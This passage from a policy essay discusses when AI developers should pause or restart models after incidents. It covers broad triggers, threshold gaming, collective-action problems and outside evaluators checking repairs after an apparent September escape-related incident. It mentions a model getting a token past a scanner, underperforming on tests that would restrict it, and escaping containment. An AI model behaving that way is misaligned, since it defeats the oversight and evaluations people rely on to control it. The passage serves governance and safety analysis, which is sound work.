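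A broader trigger, such as "the model reaches a network that it should not be able to reach", would have covered both the September incident and the GitHub post without anyone having to predict how either would happen. California combines specific grounds, such as an open recall, with the general ground of an imminent hazard. This makes routine cases predictable while still covering cases that the specific grounds do not anticipate.

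Publishing a threshold can also encourage gaming. A company that has to stop when a test score reaches 80 may stop testing at 75, or choose an easier test. A model that learns to get a token past a scanner might also learn to do badly on a test that would restrict it. A company can limit gaming by publishing the rule and the kind of ability it measures while keeping the test questions secret, with an outside evaluator holding a copy. Leaving the decision to a manager's discretion doesn't remove the problem, because a manager who relies on the same tests will get the same misleading scores.

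The hardest objection to answer is that a company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals and may reduce the total risk very little if they carry on. This is a serious argument against a strict promise by one developer, but it supports a rule that binds all of them, because each company could then stop without falling behind. The Commission can apply the same rule to every provider on the European market, but there is no equivalent for developers during training.

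Discretion is easier to defend for stopping a system than for restarting it. When an incident begins, nobody may know what is happening, and a broad power to stop the system does little harm if the pause is short. By the time a company wants to resume, it has investigated the failure and should be able to describe what it needs to repair. It can then publish the condition for restarting, name the person who will decide, and ask an outsider to confirm that the condition has been met.

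OpenAI's two conditions in September came close to this. OpenAI could also have set a pass mark for the red-teaming, such as no undetected escape in a stated number of attempts, and let METR or Redwood Research check the repairs before 1 October. Publishing full details of an unrepaired gap would help attackers, so a company might have to give the exact condition only to an evaluator at first and publish it after the repair. Waiting for an evaluator would also lengthen the pause, perhaps by weeks if few qualified people were available, so companies would need to give evaluators access before an incident.
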